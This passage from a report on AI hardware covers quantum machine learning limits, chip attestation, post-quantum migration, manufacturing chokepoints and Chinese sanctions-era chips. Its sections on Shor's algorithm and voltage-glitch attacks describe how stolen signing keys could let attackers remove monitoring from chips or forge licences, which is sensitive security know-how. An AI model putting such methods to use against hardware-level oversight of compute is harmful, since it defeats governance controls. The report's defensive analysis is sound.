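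The algorithm requires the data to be in the amplitudes already, but putting them there can take longer than the calculation. A standard quantum circuit for looking up entries in a table of 2<sup>n</sup> numbers needs 2<sup>n</sup> − n − 1 Toffoli gates. For a table of 70 billion weights, that is about 70 billion gates, which would take 12 days at 15 microseconds per gate. The accelerator with eight memory stacks described earlier could read the same weights in less than a hundredth of a second. Circuits with many more qubits need fewer steps. Researchers have also proposed a special quantum memory, but nobody has built one of useful size.

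Reading out the result is also slow. Measuring 12 qubits returns the position of one of the 4,096 entries, with larger entries more likely to appear. To estimate the whole list, the computer has to repeat the calculation many thousands of times. Quantum algorithms are therefore most useful when the user needs only a summary, such as an average. A neural network usually needs the whole list, because the next layer uses every number in it.

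### Classical algorithms that caught up

In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash described a quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers that seemed exponentially faster than any classical (non-quantum) algorithm. Two years later Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm that removed the exponential advantage.

Tang noticed that the quantum algorithm could load amplitudes quickly only if the customers' ratings were stored in a special data structure. An ordinary computer can use the same structure to pick entries at random, favoring large ones, and a modest sample is enough to produce a good recommendation. This works because a few broad patterns of taste explain most ratings.

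Tang and others then found similar classical algorithms for several other quantum machine-learning methods. The first versions were too slow to be practical, and the algorithms don't work for some problems, including many of the equations that the 2009 algorithm can solve. But they show that a fair comparison between quantum and classical computers must give both equally convenient access to the data.

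### Training landscapes that flatten

Another approach trains a quantum circuit like a neural network. An ordinary computer adjusts the circuit's settings step by step to reduce the error. To calculate each adjustment, the computer needs the slope, which is how much the error changes when a setting moves slightly.

Jarrod McClean and colleagues showed in 2018 that almost all slopes in large random circuits are close to zero, which researchers call a barren plateau. With n qubits, the typical slope can shrink in proportion to 2<sup>−n/2</sup>, which is about 0.00000003 for 50 qubits. As in stochastic computing, halving the random error takes four times as many runs, so detecting such a slope takes about 2<sup>50</sup> runs. At a million runs per second, that would take 36 years for one setting.

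Some circuits avoid barren plateaus, but Marco Cerezo and colleagues argued in 2023 that this often removes the reason for using a quantum computer. They examined the main types of circuit that provably have no plateau. These circuits use only a small, structured part of the space of 2<sup>n</sup> amplitudes, and an ordinary computer can usually simulate that part, though in some cases it first needs measurements from a quantum device.

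Cerezo and colleagues did not prove this for every circuit, and they mention artificial exceptions. A circuit with a good starting point might also train well even if its loss landscape is mostly flat. Still, their argument makes it harder to claim an advantage just because a quantum model can be trained.

### How slow gates cancel a quadratic speed-up

Many proposed uses of quantum computers in AI and optimisation rely on Grover's algorithm, which finds one correct answer among N candidates in about √N steps, a quadratic speed-up. With a trillion candidates, it needs about a million steps.

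Suppose that checking one candidate takes 32 additions of 32-bit numbers. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, counts n − 1 Toffoli gates for adding two n-bit numbers, so each check takes 32 × 31 = 992 gates. At 15 microseconds per gate, that is about 15 milliseconds. Suppose also that a few GPUs together can do 32 trillion additions per second and therefore check a trillion candidates per second. Ignoring small constant factors, the times are:

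| Candidates | GPUs | Quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>12</sup> | 1 second | 4 hours |
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 12 days | 170 days |
| 2.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 7 years | 7 years |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 32,000 years | 470 years |

The quantum computer is faster only on problems that take longer than seven years. With 1,000 times as many GPUs, the break-even point rises to about 7,000 years. Adding quantum computers helps much less, because 100 of them run a Grover search only ten times faster than one does.

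If a larger speed-up meant the quantum computer needed only the fourth root of N steps, it would break even much sooner, after about 37 seconds. A Google team that included Babbush made a similar comparison in 2021 and recommended looking for speed-ups greater than quadratic.

### The strongest positive results

Quantum computers have their clearest advantage in learning from data that are already quantum. In 2022, Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues showed that learning the properties of an unknown quantum state can take exponentially fewer experiments if a quantum memory stores two copies of the state and a computer measures them together instead of one at a time. They demonstrated an advantage with up to 40 noisy superconducting qubits. This could help scientists study materials or molecules with quantum sensors, but text and images are not quantum data.

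In 2021 Yunchao Liu, Srinivasan Arunachalam and Kristan Temme also proved an advantage for ordinary data. They constructed a classification task that a quantum computer can learn and an ordinary one can't, provided that a well-known problem in cryptography is as hard as experts believe. They built the data from that problem, so the proof does not suggest an advantage on data that people already want to analyse.

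Google made its boldest claim in September 2025, when Huang and colleagues described "generative quantum advantage". They designed quantum models that are easy to train, have no barren plateaus and produce outputs that ordinary computers are thought unable to imitate. They trained such models on a 68-qubit processor to reproduce the output patterns of quantum circuits and to find shorter circuits for simulating physics.

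This experiment is an important counterexample to the idea that every trainable quantum model is easy to simulate. But its models learned patterns that came from suitable quantum circuits, so it gives no reason to expect an advantage on language, whose patterns models running on GPUs already learn well.

### How a chip proves its identity

Quantum computers have a much stronger theoretical advantage in breaking cryptography. In a digital signature system, the owner signs a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The most common systems are RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC), which provides similar security with much shorter keys.

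AI chips use signatures for attestation, which typically takes five steps:

1. During manufacture, the chip receives a secret from which it derives its private key. The manufacturer signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. Another certificate vouches for the key that signed the first one, and so on up to the manufacturer's root key. Verifiers already know the public half of the root key.
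3. A verifier sends the chip a new random number, which prevents the chip from reusing an old answer.
4. The chip signs the number together with hashes, or short fingerprints, of its firmware, the low-level software that controls it.
5. The verifier checks the chip's signature and then each certificate up to the root.

Signatures also protect the start-up process. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain that a chip with secure boot runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed.

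### What Shor's algorithm would let an attacker forge

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that can calculate a private key from an RSA or ECC public key. For RSA, it finds the length of a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can take powers of 7 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 15. The results are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then the same four numbers again. The pattern's length is 4, and raising 7 to half that length gives 7<sup>2</sup>, or 49. The numbers on either side, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15, respectively. For a number with 617 digits, as in RSA-2048, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can find its length by making the amplitudes for wrong lengths cancel out.

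The damage would depend on whose private key the attacker calculated:

| Private key | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|
| One chip's identity key | Make another machine pass as that chip and report approved software |
| Manufacturer's root key | Certify any number of fake chips |
| Firmware-signing key | Make chips accept firmware with monitoring or limits removed |
| Licence-signing key | Issue unlimited licences to chips that need them to keep running |

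The last case matters for a proposal described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Thousands of small circuits spread across a chip would each check a licence's ECC signature before letting the chip work. Their public keys would be stored in mask ROM, memory that can't be changed after the chip is made.

An attacker who owns a chip may have cheaper options than a quantum computer. Petrie and Aarne describe attacks that briefly disturb the chip's voltage just as it checks a signature, which can make an unprotected chip accept unsigned firmware. But these attacks have to be carried out on each chip, while a single firmware-signing key would let the attacker sign firmware for every chip that trusts it. Manufacturers use such keys for years, so the attacker could spend months calculating one with a quantum computer.

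### How large a machine would it take?

In 2019, Gidney and Ekerå, in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours using 20 million noisy qubits*, gave the estimate in their title. Gidney's 2025 paper reduced the number of qubits to less than a million by using more compact arithmetic and storing idle qubits more densely. Its calculation shows where the physical qubits go:

- 1,280 idle logical qubits at 430 physical qubits each: 550,400
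- 131 active logical qubits at 1,352 each: 177,112
- Space for operations, including the production of special states for Toffoli gates: 170,352

The total is 897,864. Each run takes about 12 hours, and an attack needs nine or ten runs on average, so it takes just under five days.

Later estimates for 256-bit elliptic curves are lower still. The table gives physical qubits and total hours.

| Estimate | Target | Type of qubit | Physical qubits | Hours |
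|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå (2019) | RSA-2048 | Superconducting | 20 million | 8 |
| Gidney (2025) | RSA-2048 | Superconducting | 897,864 | 119 |
| Babbush and colleagues (March 2026) | ECC-256 | Superconducting | Under 500,000 | 0.3–0.4 |
| Cain and colleagues (March 2026) | ECC-256 | Neutral atoms | About 26,000 | 240 |
| Cain and colleagues (March 2026) | RSA-2048 | Neutral atoms | About 102,000 | 2,328 |
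| Alice & Bob (October 2026) | RSA-2048 | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 75 |
| Alice & Bob (October 2026) | ECC-256 | Cat qubits | 29,588 | 1 |

The lowest estimates depend on the most optimistic assumptions about hardware. Cain and colleagues, several of whom work for the atom-computing company Oratomic, assume the machine can check for errors every millisecond. Recent experiments took several milliseconds per check, with far fewer atoms.

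The last two rows come from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* by Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Alice & Bob, a French company that builds these qubits. Cat qubits resist bit flips, so most of the error correction can deal with phase flips alone. But the RSA estimate assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years between bit flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If a qubit went only an hour between bit flips, the attack would need about 45,000 qubits.

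Babbush and colleagues used more conventional assumptions. They withheld their circuits so that attackers could not copy them, but published a mathematical proof that the main circuit exists and works on nearly all inputs. Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026) report in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* that in June an independent team openly published a construction that needs similar resources. An online contest then produced further improvements, partly with the help of AI.

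Nvidia's H100 signs its attestation reports with a 384-bit elliptic-curve key, which is only slightly harder to break. The attack described by Babbush and colleagues needs about 4.5 logical qubits per bit of key length, or roughly 1,700 for 384 bits. If the number of gates grows with the cube of the key length, the attack would take about an hour on the machine they describe.

Existing quantum computers are far too small for these attacks. Gidney's attack needs about 760 times as many physical qubits as the largest machine listed in *Quantum Horizon* has, and they would have to work together for days. The 26,000-atom design needs 22 times as many as that machine has. IBM's Starling would have about a sixth of the logical qubits needed to break ECC-256, but its planned successor would have enough.

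### Why keys in silicon are hard to replace

A software company can replace a vulnerable signature method with an update, but a chip may check its updates with code and keys that can't be changed. The first code it runs is usually in mask ROM, and a hash of the manufacturer's public key is often in fuses that the factory can set only once. If that code can verify only ECC signatures, the manufacturer can't make it require post-quantum signatures, which are designed to resist quantum attacks. An attacker with the old private key could then sign malicious firmware that the chip would accept.

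If firmware can derive a new post-quantum key from the secret in the chip's fuses, the manufacturer can certify that key while the old signatures are still trustworthy, and later attestation reports could use it. The start-up code would remain vulnerable. Once an attack on ECC becomes possible, the manufacturer could no longer be sure which chips were genuine by checking old signatures alone.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new security hardware to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so replacing the chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. If manufacturers began in late 2026, the older chips would stop being useful for frontier AI between mid-2030 and late 2034. DARPA's target date of 2033 for a useful quantum computer falls within that period.

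### Recorded traffic and model weights

Forging signatures requires a working quantum computer at the time of the forgery. Encrypted data is vulnerable earlier, because an attacker can record it now and decrypt it later.

When a developer sends model weights between data centres, the data centres normally use public-key cryptography to agree on a temporary secret key, then encrypt the weights with a faster method such as AES. An eavesdropper can record the whole exchange and store it cheaply for a decade, since a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes. With a quantum computer, the eavesdropper could later calculate the temporary key from the recorded messages and decrypt the weights.

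The attacker does not need to break AES itself, which would be much harder. Grover's algorithm needs about 2<sup>64</sup> sequential steps to find a 128-bit AES key, which would take more than 580,000 years even at one microsecond per step.

The harm from late decryption depends on how long the weights remain valuable. A commercial model may be obsolete by the time anyone can decrypt its weights, but a model useful for cyberattacks or weapons research could remain dangerous for longer, and the developer could not recall it.

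### Post-quantum standards and support in chips

Post-quantum algorithms run on ordinary computers and rely on problems that no known quantum algorithm solves efficiently. The American standards agency NIST published its first three standards in August 2024:

- ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key.
- ML-DSA is a general-purpose signature method.
- SLH-DSA is a slower signature method that relies only on hash functions.

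Żarski and colleagues report that NIST had not finished a fourth standard, FN-DSA, by the end of September 2026. No one has proved that any of these methods is secure. In July 2026 the designers of HAWK, a signature method in the third round of another NIST selection process, withdrew it after researchers found a much better attack on its keys. Many systems therefore combine an old and a new method to exchange keys, so that an attacker has to break both.

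Protecting traffic is already fairly easy. OpenSSH, a common program for connecting to servers, uses such a combination by default, as do current Apple devices. A developer can protect transfers of model weights by updating the software at both ends, without changing the accelerators.

Post-quantum attestation requires more changes. A signature from the strongest version of ML-DSA is 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for one on a 384-bit elliptic curve, and checking it needs more memory. This would be a particular problem for the proposal to put thousands of tiny licence-checking circuits on one chip. To sign firmware, manufacturers can use LMS or XMSS, two older hash-based methods. Each key can make only a limited number of signatures, which the signer must track, but firmware updates are infrequent enough for this to work.

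Caliptra, an open-source design for the part of a chip that checks firmware and signs attestation reports, already includes post-quantum methods. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started the project in 2022. Its second generation has dedicated circuits for ML-DSA and can require both an ECC and a post-quantum signature on firmware. Nvidia's and AMD's accelerators may not contain this version, even though both companies helped start the project, so a buyer would need to check which algorithms a particular chip uses for its first boot code, certificates and reports.

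A verifier may need to trust the whole server, including its host processor. AMD's server CPUs, for example, have used a 4,096-bit RSA root key for attestation. Gidney's method would need about 2,700 logical qubits to break a key of that length, less than twice as many as for RSA-2048.

### Migration deadlines

Governments have set deadlines for replacing RSA and ECC:

| Authority | Systems | Deadline |
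|---|---|---|
| European Union | Begin the transition in all member states | End of 2026 |
| European Union | High-risk uses | End of 2030 |
| European Union | As many other systems as feasible | 2035 |
| United States | New commercial products for national security systems | From 2027 |
| United States | Remove national security systems that cannot be upgraded | 2030 |
| United States | High-impact military systems, then the rest of the military | 2030 and 2031 |
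| NIST (draft) | Discourage RSA and ECC, then disallow them | After 2030 and after 2035 |

Żarski and colleagues give the European dates, and The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking* gives the dates for American security and military systems. The National Security Agency also requires LMS or XMSS for signing firmware in national security systems, which should lead chipmakers that sell to the government to change their boot code.

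Many organisations are behind schedule. In October 2026, The Vanguard USA reported that the Government Accountability Office had reviewed 24 major federal agencies and found none fully prepared. Private AI data centres have more freedom to delay, because most of these deadlines apply to governments and their suppliers. A chip registry or licensing scheme that covers them would therefore need its own requirement for post-quantum boot code and attestation.

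## Would alternative chips still need leading-edge fabs, EUV and HBM?

Most of the best published alternative chips come from factories that do not use EUV. But the unusual parts of these chips, such as optical components or memory cells, work alongside digital circuits that get faster and more efficient on newer manufacturing lines. Large models also still need a great deal of memory.

The table gives a leading design for each technology. A process node such as "12 nm" names a manufacturing generation, not the size of any one part.

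| Technology and example | Process node | EUV | Memory | Packaging | Unusual needs | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photonic: Lightmatter | 12 nm control chips; 90 nm for earlier optical chips | No | SRAM, DRAM | Six chips, partly stacked | Lasers | GlobalFoundries, a few other photonic foundries |
| Analog in-memory: IBM and Micron | 14 nm logic | No | Stacked flash for weights | Flash bonded to logic | Precisely programmed flash | Flash makers with a logic partner |
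| Digital in-memory: d-Matrix Corsair | 6 nm | Yes | SRAM, DRAM | Several chips per package | None | TSMC |
| Neuromorphic: NorthPole | 12 nm | No | SRAM | Ordinary | None | GlobalFoundries and similar fabs |
| Neuromorphic: Loihi 2 | Intel 4 | Yes | SRAM | Ordinary | None | Intel |
| Superconducting: imec's design | About 28 nm | No | DRAM, perhaps at 77 kelvin | Cold modules | Niobium titanium nitride, cooling to 4 kelvin | Research centres such as imec |
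| Reversible: Vaire's Ice River | 22 nm | No | SRAM, DRAM | Ordinary | Resonators | Many older fabs |
| Probabilistic: Extropic's Z1 | Standard transistors | Not inherently | On-chip, plus helper chips | Ordinary | None; some rivals use magnetic devices | Ordinary foundries |
| Quantum: superconducting qubits | Older lines | No | Ordinary control computers | Wiring for extreme cold | Dilution refrigerators | IBM, Google and others |
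| Living neurons: CL1 | Electrode grid | No | Ordinary computer | Sealed culture | Stem cells, nutrients | Cortical Labs |
| DNA | None | No | Ordinary computer | Test tubes | Synthetic DNA, enzymes | DNA-synthesis companies |

### Why older factories can be enough

Finer lithography does little for optical parts, because they can't be much smaller than the wavelength of the light they guide. *AI-on-Chip Systems* puts a typical ring resonator at about 10 micrometres across. Many analog memory cells don't need the newest transistors either, since a factory can add the cells in layers above the transistors. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026) describes phase-change cells on wafers with 180-nanometre transistors. Mythic's flash chip uses a 40-nanometre process, according to *M1108 AI accelerator chip delivers up to 35 TOPS* (Jadhav, 2020).

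Chinese officials have pointed out that photonic chips do not need EUV, as Tom's Hardware's *How optical interconnects and silicon photonics emerged as AI's next hot commodity* reports. But TSMC also made Nvidia's A100, a powerful digital chip, with a 7-nanometre process that used no EUV. An alternative chip would therefore help a country without EUV only if it outperformed the digital chips that the same factories could make.

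### What the surrounding electronics need

Lightmatter's processor shows how much of an optical computer is electronic. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) describes it as photonic cores stacked on 12-nanometre control chips. Lightmatter counts 50 billion transistors and one million photonic components in the package, or 50,000 transistors per photonic component. The A100 has a similar number of transistors (54 billion) but can do up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, nearly five times as many as the photonic processor. Each Lightmatter server also needs two Intel host processors for up to eight photonic processors.

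Lightelligence's PACE has a similar structure. Hua and colleagues put its logic, memory and control circuits on a separate electronic chip. According to Lightelligence, every input starts in the electronic chip's SRAM, passes through a digital-to-analog converter and crosses tiny metal bumps to the optical chip.

These electronic chips work without leading-edge fabrication, but the need for fast converters gives developers a reason to use it. *Rethinking KV Caching for LLM Decode* (2026) cites a transmitter whose 8-bit digital-to-analogue converter processes 72 billion values per second. Its designers used a 4-nanometre process, which requires EUV. Optical modulators are even faster, so older, slower converters would leave much of the modulators' speed unused.

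Some developers avoid stacking by putting optics and electronics on one wafer. Moyer's *GF Fotonix Unites CMOS, Photonics* describes a GlobalFoundries process that combines optical components with 45-nanometre digital circuits. A processor in *Neuromorphic photonic computing with an electro-optic analog memory* uses a 90-nanometre process of this kind and has its own analog memory. But the digital circuits must then use transistors that are much larger and less efficient than those in Lightmatter's control chips.

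EnCharge's EN100, the in-memory chip that computes with capacitors, also needs no EUV, because EnCharge AI lists a 16-nanometre process for it. An EnCharge AI presentation (2025) argues that rival designs with phase-change, resistive or flash cells need "costly, niche fab options", whereas its metal capacitors need no special process. This is a competitor's claim, but Mythic's experience gives it some support. Microchip's *Mythic Selects memBrain Technology from SST* says that Mythic's next chips will use flash technology from a Microchip subsidiary. The EnCharge presentation also gives its circuits an efficiency score of 150 at 16 nanometres and 375 on an advanced node, so a company with access to a leading-edge fab could make the same design about 2.5 times as efficient.

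The laptop version of the EN100 stores large models in 32 gigabytes of DRAM, which it can read at up to 68 gigabytes per second. EnCharge AI says the workstation version has up to 128 gigabytes of LPDDR, the kind of DRAM found in phones and laptops, and can read it at up to 272 gigabytes per second. More companies can make LPDDR than HBM, but reading all 128 gigabytes takes nearly half a second. A model that filled the card and used all its weights for every token would therefore give a single user only about two tokens per second. Nvidia's B200 can read its 180 gigabytes of HBM in about a fortieth of a second.

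### Where would a trillion weights go?

A model with a trillion weights at 4 bits each takes up 500 gigabytes:

10<sup>12</sup> × 4 bits / 8 bits per byte = 500 billion bytes

Three B200s could hold it in their HBM. In resistive cells, suppose each weight takes up 0.05 square micrometres:

10<sup>12</sup> × 0.05 µm<sup>2</sup> = 50,000 mm<sup>2</sup>

A 300-millimetre silicon wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so the cells would cover 71% of it. The next table compares this estimate with existing hardware and with the smallest optical weights that Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume.

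| Where the weights are | Capacity or density | Hardware for a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| HBM, Nvidia B200 | 180 gigabytes per GPU | 3 GPUs |
| SRAM, Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 gigabytes per chip | 12 wafer-sized chips |
| SRAM, d-Matrix Corsair | 2 gigabytes per card | 250 cards |
| Resistive cells, assumed | 20 million weights per mm² | 0.7 wafers |
| Stacked flash, IBM and Micron | 4.8 million weights per mm² | 3 wafers |
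| Flash, Mythic | 1.28 billion weights per card | 782 cards |
| Phase-change cells, IBM's 64-core chip | 28,000 weights per mm² | 505 wafers |
| Optical elements, smallest estimate | 2,000 weights per mm² | 7,100 wafers |

Mythic's figure comes from a 2021 announcement in Vision Systems Design.

The estimate for resistive cells leaves out converters, wiring, control circuits, spare cells and the parts of a wafer lost to faults and cutting. It also assumes one cell per weight, although many designs use two. IBM and Micron's chip, which includes much of this overhead, needs about four times the area. *DARTH-PUM* (2026) simulates a resistive-memory chip the size of an Intel CPU, with converters and control circuits. The chip holds 3.7 or 4.1 gigabytes, depending on the type of converter, so 500 gigabytes would take at least 122 chips. Most of that capacity is in arrays for digital logic, and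 only 64 of the 4,160 arrays in each section do analog multiplication.

The sum also leaves out key-value caches, and writing to them at every token would quickly wear out flash or resistive cells. For a 70-billion-weight model, ten users with 128,000-token conversations would need about 430 gigabytes of cache, almost as much memory as the trillion weights in this example. An analog system serving many users would therefore still need a lot of DRAM or SRAM, and perhaps HBM if it had to read the caches quickly.

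Optical weights take up far more space than any electronic memory in the table. The figure of 7,100 wafers assumes 500 square micrometres per weight, and actual chips need more. Each of Lightmatter's four photonic cores measures 14 by 24.96 millimetres (Dumé 2025, *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*), or about 21,000 square micrometres per weight, including the analog circuits. Zhu and colleagues object that component density is a poor measure of optical speed, because one light channel can carry many wavelengths at once. This is a good argument about arithmetic, but extra wavelengths don't let an element store more weights.

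Photonic accelerators therefore still depend on electronic memory. *LightCode* (2025) simulated language models on a system that combined photonic and electronic processors. It found large energy savings but no gain in speed, and memory throughput was a critical bottleneck. Optical links can give processors access to a larger pool of memory, but that memory still has to be manufactured. *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* (2025) describes optically connected shared memory of up to 32 terabytes, built from HBM and ordinary DRAM.

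### New chokepoints

Photonic chips need lasers, which manufacturers usually make from compounds such as indium phosphide because silicon emits light very poorly. Moyer notes that even GlobalFoundries' combined process requires a laser outside the chip. Tom's Hardware reports that indium phosphide is said to be in short supply and that China has controlled its export since 2025. Nvidia has reportedly committed $4 billion to two American laser suppliers, Coherent and Lumentum.

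The United States and China depend on each other in the laser supply chain. Western laser makers need Chinese indium phosphide, while China's two leading makers of optical modules buy lasers from Coherent, Lumentum and Japan's Mitsubishi Electric. Optical computing could therefore give China some control over AI hardware, whereas EUV gives that control to the Netherlands and the United States. GPU clusters need the same lasers for their optical links, so China already has some of this leverage.

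The photonic processor in *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* has two modulators made of another special material, thin-film lithium niobate, and can change its weights 60 billion times a second. Suppliers of this material would have less power than laser makers, because many photonic chips use silicon modulators instead.

Photonic foundries could also become a chokepoint. GlobalFoundries' partners in 2022 included Lightmatter, Nvidia and the quantum-computing companies PsiQuantum and Xanadu (Patel, 2022, *GlobalFoundries Fotonix, The Leading Silicon Photonics Foundry For Co-packaged Optics And Processing*). Lightmatter plans to rely on GlobalFoundries and the packaging company Amkor for high-volume manufacturing. But Intel and TSMC also make photonic chips, and China has started its own production lines. The equipment is also older and easier to obtain than EUV machines,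 so blocking access to one foundry would probably have less effect.

Packaging is a more familiar constraint. Hua and colleagues say the scarcity of advanced packaging for photonics is one of the main obstacles to larger systems. Converge Digest reports that GlobalFoundries is developing packaging that would compete with TSMC's. This could give buyers more choice, but they would still need advanced packaging.

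Many quantum computers need dilution refrigerators, which mix two kinds of helium to cool qubits to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. The rarer kind, helium-3, comes mostly from the decay of tritium, which governments produced for nuclear weapons. Few companies make large dilution refrigerators, and the best known is Finland's Bluefors. Controls on these refrigerators would not stop every quantum computer, since machines that use trapped atoms need vacuum chambers and precise lasers instead. Superconducting logic works at about 4 kelvin, which simpler refrigerators can reach.

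### Which chokepoints would remain?

| Technology | Leading-edge fabs and EUV | HBM and other DRAM | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photonic | Avoidable, with less efficient electronics | Still needed | Moves some chokepoints to lasers and keeps memory and packaging |
| Analog in-memory | Avoidable | Avoidable for weights, but not for large caches | Could avoid most, if much larger chips work |
| Digital in-memory | Useful at every new node | Needed less | Mostly keeps them |
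| Neuromorphic | NorthPole avoids them, Loihi 2 does not | Avoidable with many chips | Can avoid them at a high cost |
| Superconducting | Avoidable | Still needed | Moves some to special factories and cooling |
| Reversible | Avoidable | Still needed | Keeps memory |
| Probabilistic | Avoidable for small models | Unclear for large models | Too early to judge |
| Quantum | Avoidable | Depends on the task | Moves them, but cannot replace GPUs |
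| Living neurons and DNA | Avoidable | Avoidable only for tiny tasks | Avoids them, but cannot run large models |

Digital in-memory chips still have much of the usual dependence on leading-edge fabs because their developers want the benefits of better transistors. Moyer reports in *Axelera Offers 210 TOPS For The Edge* that the start-up Axelera uses only digital logic so that it can move its design between process nodes. Axelera can therefore use an older fab, but a competitor with a newer one has an advantage.

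Among chips that have run a useful language model, NorthPole comes closest to avoiding the current chokepoints, since it needs neither EUV nor HBM. A model with a trillion weights would need at least 2,600 NorthPole chips, which would fill about 186 servers with 14 cards each. At the power draw in IBM's test, those servers would use roughly 310 kilowatts. Three B200s would use about 3 kilowatts, excluding the rest of their server, though they would probably produce far fewer tokens per second. A government that could not buy GPUs might accept the extra hardware and power use.

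## What has China built under the sanctions?

Since the American chip controls of October 2022, Chinese laboratories have announced optical, analog, neuromorphic and quantum machines. Several are impressive research devices, but none has trained a large AI model, though news reports often present them as ways around the controls. The best-known Chinese "brain-inspired" language models ran on ordinary GPUs.

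### Optical chips that recognise and generate images

Tsinghua University followed its ACCEL image classifier with Taichi in 2024. *Large-scale photonic chiplet Taichi empowers 160-TOPS/W artificial general intelligence* (2024) describes small photonic chips that combine adjustable interferometers with diffraction, which ACCEL's etched plates also use. The team split large tasks into smaller ones and ran them on several chips. The university reports that Taichi correctly identified 91.89% of handwritten characters from 1,623 categories and 87.74% of small photographs from 100 categories. Taichi also composed music and generated stylised paintings.

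Taichi's 160 TOPS/W is about 57 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100 at its advertised 8-bit peak with no weights skipped. Tsinghua calls this an on-chip figure, so a complete system would be less efficient. The paper's title mentions artificial general intelligence, but the tests were far removed from it. Live Science repeated the reference but added that nobody yet has a blueprint for such a system. The same article's comparison with other photonic chips is more informative. Taichi's network had 13.96 million artificial neurons, while the next-largest design had 1.47 million.

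The Tsinghua group has also developed a training method that the university calls fully-forward-mode training. Light passes only forwards through the optical system, so training needs no separate backward pass.

*All optical synthesis chip for large scale intelligent semantic vision generation* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes LightGen, an optical chip that generates images instead of recognising them. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tsinghua built it with more than 2 million photonic neurons. Zhang reported in the South China Morning Post that it was over 100 times faster and more energy-efficient than Nvidia's leading hardware, particularly for generating images and video, but the article's headline omitted that qualification. LightGen's results are weak evidence of how well it would run language models, which need much more memory and precise arithmetic.

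*China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* (Zhang, July 2026) describes a Peking University system that connects ordinary electronic chips, called FPGAs, with optical links running at 400 gigabits per second. The light carries data between the FPGAs, which do the computing, so the headline's phrase "optical chip" misdescribes the research. The reported hundredfold speed-up is a result about optical interconnects and algorithms, and does not show that light can replace electronic arithmetic.

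### Peking University's matrix solver

Another Peking University team used resistive memory to solve matrix equations, which means finding the unknown list of numbers x in Ax = b when the matrix A and the result b are known. Analog circuits can do this quickly but imprecisely. *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team improved the answer by repeatedly correcting it.

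The principle works with single numbers too. Suppose the equation is 3.2x = 8, but the fast circuit can only divide by 3:

1. 8 / 3 = 2.667. Multiplying this by 3.2 gives 8.533, which is 0.533 too much.
2. −0.533 / 3 = −0.178, so the new estimate is 2.489. Multiplying by 3.2 gives 7.964, which is 0.036 too little.
3. 0.036 / 3 = 0.012, so the new estimate is 2.501. The exact answer is 2.5.

In the Peking University system, an 8-by-8 array of resistive cells in a feedback circuit finds a rough solution in about 120 nanoseconds. A second chip calculates the remaining error precisely by dividing each number into 3-bit pieces and storing them in separate cells. Both chips came from a commercial 40-nanometre production line. After ten rounds of these two steps, the system solved equations with 16-by-16 matrices to 24-bit precision, which is comparable to 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. In a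 test of mobile-phone signal detection, it matched a digital processor's error rate after three rounds. This was still a laboratory set-up, in which a personal computer controlled both parts and the rough solver sat on a printed circuit board.

Peking University's *China's analogue AI chip could work 1,000 times faster than Nvidia GPU* (2025) goes well beyond these results. Zuo and colleagues compared their design with a single core of an H100, which has more than 14,000 cores. If throughput grows in proportion to the number of cores, as the paper assumes, a chip 1,000 times faster than one core would have less than a tenth of the whole GPU's throughput. The energy comparison avoids this problem, but its best case, nearly 100 times better, is also a projection.

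Using measured circuit speeds, the paper projects about ten times the throughput of one core, and three to five times the energy efficiency, for 128-by-128 matrices. Reaching 1,000 times the throughput would require faster amplifiers and a solver array with 256 times as many cells as the current one. Solving equations is also a different task from running a language model, which is mostly matrix multiplication. An equation solver could help with some advanced training methods, but a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix has 65,536 times as many entries as the largest matrix the team solved.

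### Darwin and the SpikingBrain models

In August 2025, Zhejiang University presented Darwin Monkey, a neuromorphic machine with more than two billion neurons. It contains 960 Darwin 3 chips, each of which can simulate up to 2.35 million spiking neurons. It has about twice as many neurons as Intel's Hala Point, but neuron count is a poor guide to how well a machine runs AI models. The university said the machine had run a brain-inspired model from DeepSeek, but this demonstration did not compare it with GPUs.

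SpikingBrain is better documented. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, describe two language models from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with 7 billion and 76 billion weights. The team started with an already trained transformer, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, replaced most of its attention with methods that need less computation, and trained it further on about 150 billion tokens, roughly 2% of the usual amount. The work took weeks on hundreds of C550 GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX.

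On these GPUs, the "spikes" are whole numbers that represent how many times a neuron would fire. A neuromorphic chip could expand them into actual pulses, but the team trained and ran the models without one. The most widely quoted result is that the smaller model starts answering a 4-million-token prompt more than 100 times sooner. This speedup comes mainly from the more efficient attention and needs no special hardware.

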